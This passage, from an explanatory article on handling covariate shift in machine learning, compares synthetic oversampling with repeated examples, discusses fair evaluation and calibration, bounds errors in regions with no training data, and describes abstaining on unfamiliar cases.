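| KDE or SMOTE and repeated examples | Using synthetic values instead of real ones |
| KDE or SMOTE and randomly placed points | Using the bucket counts |
| Randomly placed points and original data | Smoothing with almost the same mix |

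Suppose test error is 25% with the original data, 19% with repeated examples, 18% with KDE and 24% with randomly placed KDE points. KDE lowers the error by seven percentage points, but repeating real examples lowers it by six. If the researchers created the bias themselves, they can also test versions with the correct counts to see how much of the remaining error comes from wrong counts.

Chung and colleagues used random placement only in the image test, and they report no comparison with repeated real examples. Their weights also follow a different rule from the one above. Their results therefore do not show how much of any benefit comes from the synthetic examples and how much from changing the mix.

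A fair comparison gives every version the same tuning effort and the same information about deployment. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that carefully tuned ordinary training matched most methods designed for new domains when all followed the same selection protocol. Chung and colleagues themselves call it meaningless to choose buckets by performance on the training data when there may be a shift.

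An evaluation should report test error as its main result, alongside calibration, both overall and in the regions that received new points. In the 2024 credit study, reweighting the training data raised AUC from 0.798 to 0.804 but worsened the Brier score from 0.182 to 0.184. The generalisation gap is also worth reporting, but not on its own.

Detecting small differences also requires enough independent test cases. The best method in that study raised AUC to 0.817, averaged over 100 combinations of training splits and resampled test sets, but all the combinations reused the same 1,967 loans. An AUC of 0.80 on that many loans has a standard error of about 0.01, although comparing models on the same loans removes some of the noise.

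### Errors in an empty region

Suppose deployment cases are split evenly between regions A and B, but all the training examples come from A. If a model gets 10% of cases in A wrong, its overall error in deployment could be anywhere from 5% to 55%. Splitting or reweighting the A examples cannot narrow that range.

Garg and colleagues prove that the training distribution and the deployment inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if they also determine p(y|x) in deployment. The covariate shift assumption meets this condition where the training data cover the deployment cases. In a region with no training data, the modeller needs labels or a further assumption about p(y|x). As *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out, more unlabelled inputs describe the deployment distribution more precisely but cannot show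 which of the possible labelling rules is true.

Unlabelled deployment inputs are enough to bound the effect of a correction on the error rate. If two classifiers make the same prediction for a case, they are either both right or both wrong. So if augmentation changes the predictions for 3% of deployment inputs, it cannot raise or lower the error rate by more than three percentage points, whatever the true labels are. This bound holds even in regions with no training data, but it does not show whether the change is an improvement.

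A modeller can also avoid making predictions for cases unlike those in the training data. Chauhan and colleagues train one network to recognise patients like those in the study and another to predict the outcome, and use the predictions only for patients the first network recognises. The other patients get no prediction, so a hospital would need another way to assess them.
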